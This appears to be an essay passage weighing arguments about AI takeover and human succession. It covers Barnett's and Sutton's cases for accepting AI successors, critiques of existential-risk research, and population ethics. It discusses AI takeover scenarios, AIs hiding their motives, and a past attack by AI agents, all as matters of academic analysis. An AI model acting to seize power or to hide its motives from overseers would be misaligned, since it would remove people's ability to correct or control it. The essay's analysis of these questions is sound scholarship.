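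The model shows why ignorance about AIs' values does not justify treating them as equal to humans, whose values are partly known. But the factor of 1,000 comes from treating AI values as a random draw. If training on human writing gave AIs a 50% chance of including utilitarianism, with the same influence as among humans, its expected share would be half its share among humans. If the chance were 20% but AIs gave it ten times the influence, its expected share would be double that among humans.

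Barnett thinks the second possibility is realistic because humans do poorly by utilitarian standards. Few people are total utilitarians, and when people bring large numbers of conscious creatures into existence, it is usually for food. Most would also rather leave wild land alone than cover it with data centres full of happy minds.

He also asked whether Rohin should worry as much about future humans, since everyone alive will die and leave the world to people with different values, and utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Rohin said that he would regret descendants who glorified war and slavery, but that he had much more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs. That seems a fair reason to favour humans somewhat. Given the figures in the table, a slight advantage for humans is enough for a total utilitarian to demand extreme caution, although an equally slight advantage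 for AIs would reverse the advice.

Some of Barnett's critics prefer to keep the choice open, because people who stay in control can still hand the future to AIs later if that turns out to be best, but may never regain control once they lose it. Barnett objects that this gives special weight to human judgment. The argument depends only on the handover being harder to reverse than the delay, not on human judgment being especially good. But keeping the choice open is worth little if people never consider whether to hand over control, or ignore the answer they reach.

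In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) expects human control to go badly because, by default, nobody would steer the future towards what is good. They think such a future would have less than 10% of the value of a fair compromise between reasonable moral theories. If there are moral truths, they think that compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best future, which puts the default human future below 1% of the best. An AI civilisation that achieved only 2% of the best would then be worth more than twice as much as a human one.

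However, Bentham's Bulldog wants people to hand over most major decisions to AIs only if there is strong evidence that the AIs are not hiding their motives. The AIs should also be good at philosophy, open to changing their minds and practised in less important decisions. Meeting these conditions requires much of the safety work that advocates of delay want time for. So even someone with very low hopes for human rule can see a takeover by untested AIs as a serious loss.

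### Those who welcome successors

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), thinks people should feel positive about the prospect of AI taking over from humanity. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that either AIs or technologically augmented humans will inevitably take over. He reasoned that no single authority governs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

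Sutton sees replacement by AI as one of the great transitions in the universe's history, like the formation of stars and the beginning of life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. He says people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. He is more open to change because he considers the current state of the world "pretty bad", and he thinks it would be presumptuous for one species to insist on controlling the whole future.

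Patel accepted that succession would happen, but he did not think kinship with AIs was enough to make it welcome. He said that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily give them power for that reason. He thought people should try to give AIs good values, as parents do with children, without planning their lives for them. Sutton agreed with the general idea, though he wondered whether there were any values everyone could agree on. He added that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people".

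That condition is hard to reconcile with Sutton's case for inevitability. If the most intelligent beings will gain power whatever anyone else wants, people may have no chance to refuse. Even if some succession is certain, people may still be able to influence what kind of AIs take over. Sutton accepts that the outcome could be good or bad. Anyone who agrees has a reason to care about safety, even if they would welcome the right kind of AI as humanity's successor.

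### Force and loyalty

People can also object to a takeover without claiming that the AI civilisation would be worth less. If AIs seized power by killing or subduing people, they would wrong those people however well they used the universe afterwards. Developers who knowingly exposed everyone to that risk without consent might also wrong them. Many people who reject utilitarianism would consider these wrongs reason enough to object, whatever the value of v.

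The argument that replacement would wrong living people covers only some forms of replacement. Barnett expects unaligned AIs to seek legal rights, jobs and property more often than to attempt a coup. If people freely had fewer children and left more and more of the world to AIs, humanity could disappear without anyone using force. The wrong done to living people also does not grow with the number of future lives, so it can justify strict safety rules but not the enormous delays that Bostrom's 2003 comparison allows.

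One reader replied to Barnett that present people have obligations to the next few generations as well. He argued that each generation inherits institutions and obligations from the last and has no right to trade away its successors' influence to AIs. He thought obligations to people in the very distant future were much weaker.

Others simply prefer humanity, and one critic said he was happy to value a continuing human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Barnett compares this preference to that of a nationalist who cares more about the nation than about its citizens, and suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to show how arbitrary it sounds. He is also partial, but to his family, friends and other people alive now. The critics replied that every judgment of value starts from somebody's values, including the utilitarian judgment that only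 sentience or preferences matter.

Most people accept partiality towards family, so it is hard to call loyalty to humanity unreasonable simply because it is partial. But people who argue from this loyalty should say so, because an impartial utilitarian has no reason to share it. They should also say how much weight it deserves against the lives that would be lost because of a delay.

Barnett tried to show that most people give little weight to preserving the human species. He imagines two futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys 100 more years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first, and they probably would. But this shows only that they wouldn't give up 100 good years and suffer for two years to preserve the species. A better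 test would give living people the same 100 good years in both futures and vary only who came next. Anyone who preferred new humans to equally happy aliens would have the preference that Barnett describes, and the number of good years they would give up to have humans come next would show how strong that preference was.

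## The charge that a worldview is built into the field

Barnett charges that advocates of delay rely on one unstated preference, for the human species. Other critics go further and think that a whole worldview has shaped the vocabulary and methods of existential risk research, and that people who adopt the vocabulary also adopt the worldview.

A charge like this can make four different claims:

1. The assumption is present in the argument.
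2. It is unargued, because the people who rely on it have never defended it.
3. The conclusion needs it, because no other argument would support the same conclusion.
4. It is false.

Showing that an argument makes an assumption does not show that its conclusion needs the assumption or that the assumption is false. A doctor might tell a patient to stop smoking on the unstated assumption that the patient wants to live to 100. A critic who points this out has shown that the assumption is present and perhaps unargued, but the advice does not need it, since someone who hopes only to reach 70 should stop smoking too. To defeat a conclusion, a critic has to show both that it needs the assumption and that the assumption is false. If the assumption is needed but merely disputed, the conclusion is no more certain than the assumption.

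### Three pillars

Cremer and Kemp (2024) give the most detailed version of the charge in *Democratising Risk*. They wrote as insiders. When they released the preprint in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" based on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism holds that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the present human condition, with far longer lives, greater intelligence and more capacity for pleasure. Total utilitarianism applies the total view to actions, so that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being.

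Together, the three pillars imply that a future with the most advanced technology possible could be enormously valuable, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that people have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure.

Cremer and Kemp trace the approach to Bostrom's papers of 2002, 2003 and 2013 and find it in most of the field's popular books. By May 2021, the 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24. Both critics and admirers cite Bostrom, so these numbers do not measure agreement, but they do show that the field starts from his definitions.

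The approach is what sociologists call an ideal type, a simplified model that no single author has to match in full. Cremer and Kemp compare it to "capitalism", a word that covers many different economies. This makes the charge hard to test against any one author. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, say their case for strong longtermism does not depend on the total view. Cremer and Kemp reply that the non-utilitarian case for strong longtermism is weak so far. They argue that concern for a civilisation's virtues or for obligations between generations can explain why extinction would be terrible, but not why the far future should outweigh the present.

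That reply is persuasive, and it limits the charge. If many moral views condemn extinction, the modest conclusion does not depend on the three pillars, though the priority conclusion may well depend on at least one of them.

### Extinction or lost potential

Cremer and Kemp's main example of a value hidden in a term is "existential risk." They compare Bostrom's definition with one from Ord, based on lost long-term potential, and one from Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord, based on lost expected value. In all three, they say, the tragedy is the loss of future value, not the suffering or death of existing people.

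Replacing "lost potential" with "the extinction of *Homo sapiens*" and checking which scenarios still count would show how much this matters.

| Scenario | Catastrophe by lost potential? | Catastrophe by extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Civilisation collapses for good, but some people survive | Yes | No |
| Technology stops advancing for good, and people live well on Earth for a billion years | Yes | No |
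| AI takes over for good and leaves people alive but powerless | Yes | No |
| AI kills everyone and builds a flourishing civilisation | Disputed | Yes |
| People freely turn themselves into posthumans, and the old species dies out | No | Yes |

Permanent stagnation is the critics' strongest example. Bostrom's 2013 paper defines four kinds of existential catastrophe by reference to "technological maturity", the stage at which economic productivity and control over nature are about as high as they can be. Humanity can die out before reaching it, survive but never reach it (permanent stagnation), reach it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it and then be ruined. Even a comfortable plateau therefore counts as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent. Cremer and Kemp object that this makes a fair and sustainable world lasting a billion years morally equivalent to extinction in a nuclear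 war. The definition alone does not imply this, because two outcomes can both be existential catastrophes without being equally bad. But Forethought's survival formula comes close to what they describe, since it treats a happy future confined to Earth as a catastrophe on a par with extinction.

The definition also matters for AI policy, where it favours building the technology. If humanity can reach technological maturity only with superintelligent AI, a permanent ban on such AI would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, though not by the extinction test. Cremer and Kemp call this a trap, in which people must either build very dangerous technology or suffer the catastrophe of never having built it. The dilemma arises only if the ban is permanent, since Bostrom's 2003 comparison allows a delay of millions of years in return for a small gain in safety.

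Work to stop AI from killing everyone easily passes the substitution test. An AI takeover that left people alive would be excluded, but nobody needs a theory of technological maturity to object to permanent powerlessness. The substitution does change the risk estimates. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction. AI is the largest part of Ord's estimate, which includes takeovers that people survive.

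Ord tries to avoid disputes about value by leaving "potential" open, so that it covers every future humanity could have. He proposes that people first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then spend a long time deciding together what they want, a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can tell which risks threaten our potential without some idea of what that potential is. Keeping options open also requires deciding which options are worth keeping. They add that Ord is not neutral in practice, because the last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells on expansion into space, and the book treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe but doesn't explain why.

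The circularity is real, but it affects only some cases. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost nobody would want to live in a nuclear winter, and that most people would agree on avoiding extinction. Life without agriculture or industry is also a weaker example than they suggest. They say that people who value virtue, freedom or equality may not find such a future abhorrent, but someone replying to *Democratising Risk*, a companion post on the EA Forum, pointed out that it could mean 48.6% of children dying young. People can condemn that without being utilitarians or wanting to settle space. It is harder to condemn a prosperous future in which technology stops advancing without some view about what technology is for.

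Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the definitions are vague is stronger. The definitions leave unclear how much potential humanity must lose, how sure we must be that the loss is permanent, and how likely the loss must be. So two researchers could agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree about whether it poses an existential risk.

Cremer and Kemp propose to divide the field into four parts. Two would study the probability of global catastrophes and of human extinction, a third would study how bad extinction would be, and a fourth would study which forms of society are good or bad. A forecaster could then estimate the chance that AI kills everyone without taking a position on posthumans. This is good advice, although it leaves permanent dictatorship without an obvious place among the risks. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with a list of dystopias that most moral views reject.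 The extinction test also depends on values, since it singles out one species, which is what Barnett objects to.

Cremer and Kemp show that the definitions contain a value judgment, and that some entries on the list, such as stagnation, depend on it. Their case that the judgment is unargued is weaker, because they credit Bostrom with stating his transhumanism openly, and his papers defend it. They do not try to show that the judgment is false, and in the companion post they say they agree with parts of all three pillars.

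### Who gets to decide

Cremer and Kemp object on democratic grounds that a small and unusual group should not decide which risks everyone else must run. They describe the field as clustered around Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and heavily dependent on a few very rich donors. By December 2021, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million in grants for potential risks from AI, though not all of those risks were existential. Cremer and Kemp also think that few people worldwide accept the three pillars, a claim that surveys can test.

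Cremer and Kemp argue that when nobody knows which moral view is correct, it is dangerous to rely on one that few people share, particularly if it can justify extreme measures. They concede that an unusual view may still be right, so their objection does not show that the pillars are false. One of their examples is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might destroy civilisation by default. Bostrom considered a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers can send drones or police to stop a suspect. Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring autocrat could adopt such proposals. They point out that the threat of nuclear war already led the United States to give one person the power to launch its weapons.

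They want citizens' assemblies to examine proposed policies before governments adopt them. They cite research by Hong and Page in which a varied group of problem-solvers was more accurate than a more uniform group, even when the varied group's members were individually less accurate. They also expect ordinary citizens to reject some policies that an expected-value calculation could recommend, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a minuscule rise in the chance of an intergalactic utopia.

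The example counts against the most extreme form of the priority conclusion. Shulman and Thornley also want longtermists to go no further than citizens will accept. But an electorate isn't neutral between the moral views in dispute, because future people cannot vote. Someone replying to the companion post complained that Cremer and Kemp never discuss this. A vote would protect future people only as far as living voters cared about them. Democratic control may still be the fairest arrangement, but someone who gives future people full weight has a reason to want limits on it.

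A more practical worry is that researchers' need for funding discourages criticism. About 20 reviewers read Cremer and Kemp's paper, which went through 28 versions. Cremer and Kemp say that senior colleagues warned them privately that criticism might lose them grants, and that some people tried to stop them from publishing. MacAskill replied that he was sorry to hear this and offered to help fund more criticism, and representatives of two funders said that publishing the paper would not count against anyone. Even so, if researchers believe that criticism is risky, an assumption can go undebated for years even if nobody intends that.

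### What the methods leave out

Cremer and Kemp find assumptions in the field's methods as well as in its terms. Existential risk researchers tend to list hazards, such as AI, pandemics and asteroids, and ask whether each could kill everyone. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also studies how exposed people are to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and what new dangers their response might create. Cremer and Kemp suspect the focus on hazards comes from technological determinism, the belief that technologies arrive whether or not people want them. If AI is coming anyway, there seems little point in asking who is building it or whether they could stop.

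The critics' evidence is that *The Precipice* ranks AI as the greatest risk of the next century but recommends research into safely aligned AI instead of a delay, a halt or public control. They reply that people have stopped dangerous technologies before. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty banning such weather modification seems to have curtailed further research.

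The recommendation may have another explanation. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that people in AI safety long treated talk of slowing AI down as almost taboo, for fear of looking like Luddites. He says this changed in about 2022. Many of them, including Lifland, have since called for pauses, so the field's concern about AI evidently did not depend on the assumption that nobody can stop it.

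Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden assumptions in the academic literature on AI as an existential risk. In September 2024, they searched two large databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 records. Removing duplicates left 188, reading the abstracts left 110, and reading the papers themselves left 81. At least two of the three authors read each paper with three questions in mind:

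- How do the papers define AI, and how do they connect it with existential risk?
- How do they deal with time, probability and plausibility?
- Which material, institutional, economic and social conditions do they discuss?

On the first question, they found that many papers treat AI as a human-like rival and measure its progress by contests such as chess and Go. A sizeable share define dangerous AI by its consciousness, sentience or autonomy. One paper predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. They say that such papers usually assume machine consciousness without explaining how it would arise, and define artificial general intelligence poorly.

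Papers in the field very often give calculated probabilities and dates. One argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another gives a 5% chance of human-level AI within a few years. Bareis and his co-authors think such numbers make guesses look objective and make their authors look like experts.

The most striking result, on the third question, was that almost none of the papers discuss chips, investment, politics or who owns the technology. They describe AI as if it develops by itself. A rare exception compares out-of-control AI to the corporate economy, which already manipulates people in pursuit of a single goal, a return on capital.

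### How much the review can show

Some of these results may follow from how the authors chose the papers. They searched for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", and kept only papers that focus mainly on existential risk. A study of chip supply or corporate power that never uses those phrases would not appear, even if it covered in detail who will control AI. The authors also acknowledge that critics seem to publish outside the two databases.

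Many of the field's leading advocates also publish outside peer-reviewed journals. *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* are books, and much of the argument takes place in reports and on forums. Bareis and colleagues mention an earlier review which found that work without peer review dominates the debate. They left such work out because they expected indexed journals to demand rigorous argument. Their findings cast doubt on that expectation, since the faults they found could as easily mean that journals accept weak papers on this subject as that the best arguments for AI risk are weak. They also report most of their findings with phrases such as "many papers" and "almost no contribution" instead of counts, so it is hard to tell how common each fault is.

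The date of the search also matters, because it took place nearly two years before the attack by AI agents that helped change Amodei's mind. The attack came nowhere near causing human extinction, but it makes it harder to call loss of control pure speculation.

Even if the findings are accurate, the argument for AI risk does not need everything the authors criticise. Häggström states the basic case in three premises: people can build a machine far better than any human at the mental skills needed to take over the world, they may do so fairly soon, and the machine's goals may conflict with human welfare unless people take care to prevent this. None of these premises includes the claim that the machine will be conscious or that future people matter.

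The missing social conditions are a more serious gap, because the second and third premises depend on who builds AI and under what pressures. But including those conditions could raise the estimated risk as easily as lower it. A shortage of chips might slow progress, while a race between companies or countries might leave less time for safety work.

The complaint about numbers is also partly fair. For instance, Shulman and Thornley's estimate of how far their programme would cut the risk is not based on a model. However, someone who wants governments to give AI risk a low priority also relies on a judgment about how likely it is. Stating that judgment as a number at least lets others challenge it.

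Bareis and his co-authors therefore show that part of the literature contains several questionable assumptions, and that many papers include no argument for them. They do not show that the case for AI safety needs those assumptions. They also do not show that the feared outcomes are implausible, since they acknowledge that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven. Their conclusion that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to something policymakers should prioritise goes beyond what the review supports.

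They also misdescribe longtermism. They say it holds that the lives of all possible future people "are more valuable than those currently living on Earth". This is wrong if it means that each future life is worth more than a present one, because Greaves and MacAskill give them the same weight. If it means that all future lives together are worth more than all present ones, it is close to what longtermists think, but their reason is that there could be many more future lives. Häggström's description of the view also starts from the vast number of lives that may lie ahead.

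The two versions call for different objections. Ranking future people above present ones would be a strange prejudice, and few readers would need an argument against it. Anyone who disputes the claim that equal lives add up has to reject equal weight, reject adding lives together, or doubt that anyone can influence the distant future. Bareis and his co-authors also attribute to longtermism a duty to maximise the total value in the universe. Some longtermists accept this duty, but it comes from total utilitarianism.

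### Where the goal came from

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, direct their criticism at the attempt to build AGI in the first place. In the paper introduced on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, they argue that the moral framework behind much of this effort has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The two coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series on modern eugenics for a magazine, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

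According to Häggström, Torres concludes from this history that nobody should trust the people who call for a slowdown today. Torres argues that they come from the same movements as the people who want AI as fast as possible, and that they will join the race once they believe they have solved the technical problem of alignment. Häggström finds some support for this, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement warning of extinction from AI and then kept racing to build it.

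An idea's origin does not make it false, and an argument for avoiding extinction is no worse because some of its proponents also held repugnant views. But origins can matter in two ways. If most believers learned an idea from the same few books, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. And people's wider commitments help to predict what they will do. Amodei opposes a pause partly because of what AI could do for medicine and poverty, which is roughly what Torres would expect. Lifland wants research to stop as soon as possible, and it is too early to say what he would support if alignment were solved.

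The link with eugenics bears more on the case for building AGI than on the case for making it safe. A transhumanist who hopes to create superior beings has something in common with a eugenicist who hoped to breed superior people, and it is reasonable to ask who decides what "superior" means. But a person can want to stop AI from killing people without ranking anyone. The case for building AGI does not always rely on the hope of creating superior beings either. Bostrom's 2026 argument for building it quickly is based only on longer and better lives for people who already exist.

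*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) distinguishes a concept, a broad idea that most people can accept, such as justice, from a conception, which is one group's detailed interpretation of it. AI safety is a concept, and the ideas that Gebru and Torres attack belong to one conception of it, which takes a particular view of AGI's place in human history. A critic who rejects that conception can still develop a better conception of AI safety.

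Gebru and Torres describe a history in which certain values were present among the people who made AGI a goal, and they make a fair case that companies often treat the goal as needing no defence. Their history does not show that AI safety depends on those values, or that the values are mistaken. Häggström also accuses them of unfairly quoting Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI. Hinton called the possibility of machines replacing humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but according to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out the end of his sentence, where he said that both are happening now and need urgent attention.

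### The critics' own assumptions

Critics of the field have unstated premises too. Häggström suggests that some AI ethicists see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so struggle to understand a disaster that would kill everyone alike. He calls this part of his essay speculative. Like the genealogy he objects to, it explains why people might hold a belief but does not show that the belief is wrong.

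A better example is the premise that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms such as bias, surveillance and the power of large companies. Bareis and his co-authors state it as a general rule that resources spent on one future are lost to other concerns. This is a factual claim, and the limited evidence suggests the opposite. Häggström cites Grunewald's study of the months after public concern about AI extinction surged in the spring of 2023. On several measures, AI ethics gained attention and resources over the rest of that year, although other causes could explain the rise. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of work on AI ethics. If the two causes help each other, critics do not need to discredit AI safety to advance AI ethics.

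Where money is limited, critics who would spend it on present harms also need a value premise or a factual one. They may think that harm to already disadvantaged people deserves extra weight, or that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Both positions are respectable, but they need the same kind of defence that the critics demand from longtermists. Cremer and Kemp do better than most here, because they state their preference for democracy openly and give evidence for it.

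Häggström still accepts the core longtermist argument for AI safety, but he has become less keen to use it in public. He thinks appealing to people millions of years away is needlessly roundabout when AI might kill us and our families within years. Critics who suspect a hidden worldview may find this alarming. Leaving out the longtermist argument is harmless if an advocate wants only what the danger to living people can justify. But if the advocate also asks for sacrifices that make sense only for the sake of future generations, the omission hides a premise that the request depends on.

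## Whether it is a loss if future people never exist

Asking people to make sacrifices now so that humanity can survive for millions of years usually assumes premise 5, that losing the future would be a great moral loss even if nobody is left to suffer it. Whether that is true is a question in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, examines what each of the main theories implies about human extinction.

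Suppose a world has ten people, and a number measures how well each person's whole life goes. A life at 10 is excellent, a life at 1 is barely worth living, and a life below 0 is not worth living. The ten can use up everything they have and be the last people, or give up a little so that others can live after them.

| Outcome | The ten people alive now | People born later |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | 10 each | Nobody |
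| Good | 9 each | 20 people at 9 |
| Crowded | 9 each | 200 people at 1 |
| Mixed | 9 each | 20 people at 9 and 2 people at −10 |

The next table scores the four outcomes on five views. A higher score is better.

| View | What counts | Ending | Good | Crowded | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Everyone's well-being, added up | 100 | 270 | 290 | 250 |
| Average | Everyone's well-being, divided by the number of people | 10 | 9 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
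| Critical-level | How far each life is above or below a set level, here 2 | 80 | 210 | −130 | 186 |
| Present-people | The well-being of the ten | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Simple asymmetry | The well-being of the ten, minus the misery of later people | 100 | 90 | 90 | 70 |

### Views that count everyone

The total view gives the clearest reason to regret extinction, but it ranks Crowded above Good. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the general version of this the repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes him as saying that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

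There is also a worse version. If we add 50 people at −10 and another 500 at 1 to Crowded, the total is still 290, so the total view still prefers this world to Good. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls this the very repugnant conclusion. On the total view, enough lives barely worth living can make up for any number of people suffering, however badly.

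Some defenders of the total view avoid both conclusions by dividing well-being into higher goods, such as creativity and understanding, and lower pleasures. They compare the totals of higher goods first and use lower pleasures only to break ties. If lives at 9 contain higher goods and lives at 1 do not, Good is better than Crowded however many people Crowded contains. But this view also implies that one life with a tiny amount of higher good can outweigh any number of lives that are slightly worse than nothing.

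The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it implies what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion: adding miserable people can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. If 20 people at 1 join the ten in Ending, the average falls to 4. If two people at −10 join them instead, it falls only to 6.7, so the average view ranks this outcome higher.

The average also depends on beings whom the decision does not affect. Most creatures that have ever lived and may matter morally were wild animals, and Mogensen thinks there is some reason to fear that their lives were bad on average. Suppose 100 animals at −3 lived before our ten people. The average is then −1.8 in Ending, −0.2 in Good and −0.03 in Crowded, so Crowded now ranks first and Ending last on the average view. Someone who holds this view has to know how well ancient animals lived, and perhaps animals on other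 planets, before deciding whether humanity should continue.

Critical-level views rank the four outcomes most naturally, with Good first and Crowded last. On these views, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above the critical level. But if that level is 2, adding 25 people at 1 lowers the score by 25, while adding two people at −10 lowers it by only 24, so these views also lead to the sadistic conclusion.

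A positive critical level also changes which AI futures look attractive. The economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of digital copies of human brains, where most copies would exist for only minutes or hours to finish a single task. This could be a very good world on the total view, if the copies enjoy their short lives. Mogensen says it looks like a moral catastrophe on a critical-level view, because lives that short would almost certainly fall below the critical level.

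### Views that count only some people

On the present-people view, Ending is best because the ten are better off in it. This fits the idea that people who never exist miss nothing. But Good, Crowded and Mixed tie at 90, so someone who holds this view has no reason to prefer a happy next generation to a miserable one, unless people alive now care about it.

Other narrow person-affecting views do count future people, but only when an outcome is worse for those particular people. These views face the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive them, and almost any large policy changes the timing. If the later people in Crowded would be different from those in Good, they can't complain about living in Crowded, because they would not have existed in Good. A 20-year pause in AI development would also change who is born. So on a narrow view, people born after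 a badly managed transition to AI would have no complaint about it, as long as their lives were worth living.

Wide person-affecting views avoid this by ignoring which individuals exist. A simple version matches the 20 later people in Good with any 20 of the later people in Crowded and counts a loss of 8 for each, or 160 in all. It ignores the other 180 people in Crowded, because adding lives worth living is neutral. Good is then better than Crowded, but Ending still ranks first. It is hard to explain why having someone at 1 instead of someone at 9 is a loss, while having nobody instead of someone at 9 is not.

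Many people's intuitions fit another view, the asymmetry. A couple who know that their child would suffer terribly have a strong reason not to conceive, but they do nothing wrong by staying childless if they know that the child would be happy. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) describes this as the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but aren't required to create good ones, and asks how to fit it into a complete theory that also handles uncertainty. Uncertainty is a problem because every birth carries some risk of misery. If the likely happiness counts for nothing, even a small risk seems to be a decisive reason against having any children.

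The philosopher Nils Holtug used this to argue that the asymmetry favours extinction. Some of the billions of people still to come will be miserable, and on this view the happiness of the others cannot make up for it. In the example, Mixed has the lowest score on the simple asymmetry. If there were 100 trillion future lives and more than one in 12,500 were miserable, the miserable lives would outnumber the people alive today. So if each miserable life is as bad as the death of a person alive now, even saving everyone alive would not be worth the misery that followed.

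### Greedy neutrality

Mogensen replies that Holtug's argument assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. The philosopher John Broome showed that people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to deny this, although he himself took that as a reason to reject the view that happy lives are neutral.

Suppose first that adding happy people leaves the world exactly as good as before. We could add 20 people at 8 to Ending, or the same 20 people at 9. Both results would be exactly as good as Ending, and therefore as each other. But the result with the 20 at 9 is better, since nobody else loses anything. The world with the added people must therefore be neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good as the world without them.

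This leads to a surprising result:

1. Add 20 people at 1 to Ending, and leave the original ten at 10. The new lives are worth living, so the result is not worse than Ending.
2. Now move everyone to 9, which turns that world into Good. Total well-being rises from 120 to 270 and everyone is equally well off, so this is an improvement.
3. Good is therefore not worse than Ending.

The ten people are still worse off in Good, and the only other difference is 20 happy lives that were supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can offset a loss. By similar reasoning, happy lives can offset some miserable ones, in which case the asymmetry does not favour extinction after all. Someone could resist this by denying that any gain to one person makes up for severe misery in another.

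However, greedy neutrality can cancel gains too. Mogensen points out that adding neutral lives might cancel other good reasons for humanity to continue, even if all those lives would be well worth living. A person who accepts the asymmetry may then be unable to say that survival is better overall than extinction. They can still say that killing everyone would wrong the people killed, but that is a claim about what people may do to each other rather than about which outcome is better.

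### Why no view is the default

It is tempting to look for a theory with none of these problems. Arrhenius had already shown, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), that any ranking based on well-being alone that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive implications. The 2011 theorem uses five conditions that are even harder to reject:

- **Equality:** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them has the same well-being, which is higher than anyone's in the other, then it is the better one.
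- **Limited priority:** Giving enough people excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living can justify making one other person slightly worse off.
- **No elitism:** Making the best-off person slightly worse off can be justified if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level.
- **No sadism:** There is some number of miserable lives that would never be a better addition to the world than people with lives worth living, however many of those people there are.
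- **Quality:** For any existing population, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number that are barely worth living.

Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations can meet all five conditions. The core of the proof compares five populations, where 1, 2 and 3 are the lowest levels of a life worth living.

| Population | Who is in it |
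|---|---|
| A | People with excellent lives, and some miserable people |
| B | Fewer people with excellent lives, and everyone else at 3 |
| C | Many more people, all at 3 |
| D | As many people as in C, all at 1 or 2 |
| E | The people with excellent lives from A, and a great many people at 1 |

A is at least as good as B by limited priority. B is at least as good as C by quality together with limited priority. C is better than D by equality, D is at least as good as E by no elitism, and E is at least as good as A by no sadism. Together, these comparisons imply that A is better than itself.

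Some philosophers respond that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Arrhenius answers that the problem returns when people have to act, because one can construct choices in which every option is wrong. Simply saying that some populations cannot be compared does not help either, since the theorem also covers incomplete rankings.

So showing that a rival view has an ugly implication isn't enough to reject it. A critic who rejects the total view because of the repugnant conclusion has to say which other condition they would give up. A longtermist who thinks person-affecting views are confused because of the non-identity problem has to do the same, since the total view violates the quality condition. The present-people view needs a defence as much as the total view does. It may look like a cautious starting point because it makes no claims about people who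 don't exist, but it gives no weight to the suffering of a child born next year.

Some of these views may still be more plausible than others, since people can reasonably think that one condition is much easier to give up than another. People can also agree about what to do without a perfect theory. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* considers whether every population theory might support the same climate policy, which would make the puzzles irrelevant in practice. Similarly, every theory might support modest spending on AI safety, but they are much less likely to agree about long delays, where the interests of living and future people conflict directly.

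### Whether the future would be good

On the total view, we should prevent extinction only if future lives would be good on balance. Parfit thought that our descendants might make the future very good, but that possibility doesn't show that future lives would be good on balance.

How much misery it takes to make future people's existence bad overall depends on how much weight misery gets relative to happiness. In Mixed, the later people have 180 units of happiness between them and 20 of misery. If a unit of misery counts the same as a unit of happiness, their existence is clearly good. If it counts nine times as much, the happiness and misery cancel out, and if it counts for more than that, it would be better if none of them were born. Some people hold that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering. On that view, called negative utilitarianism, a larger human future is bad if it adds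 any suffering at all.

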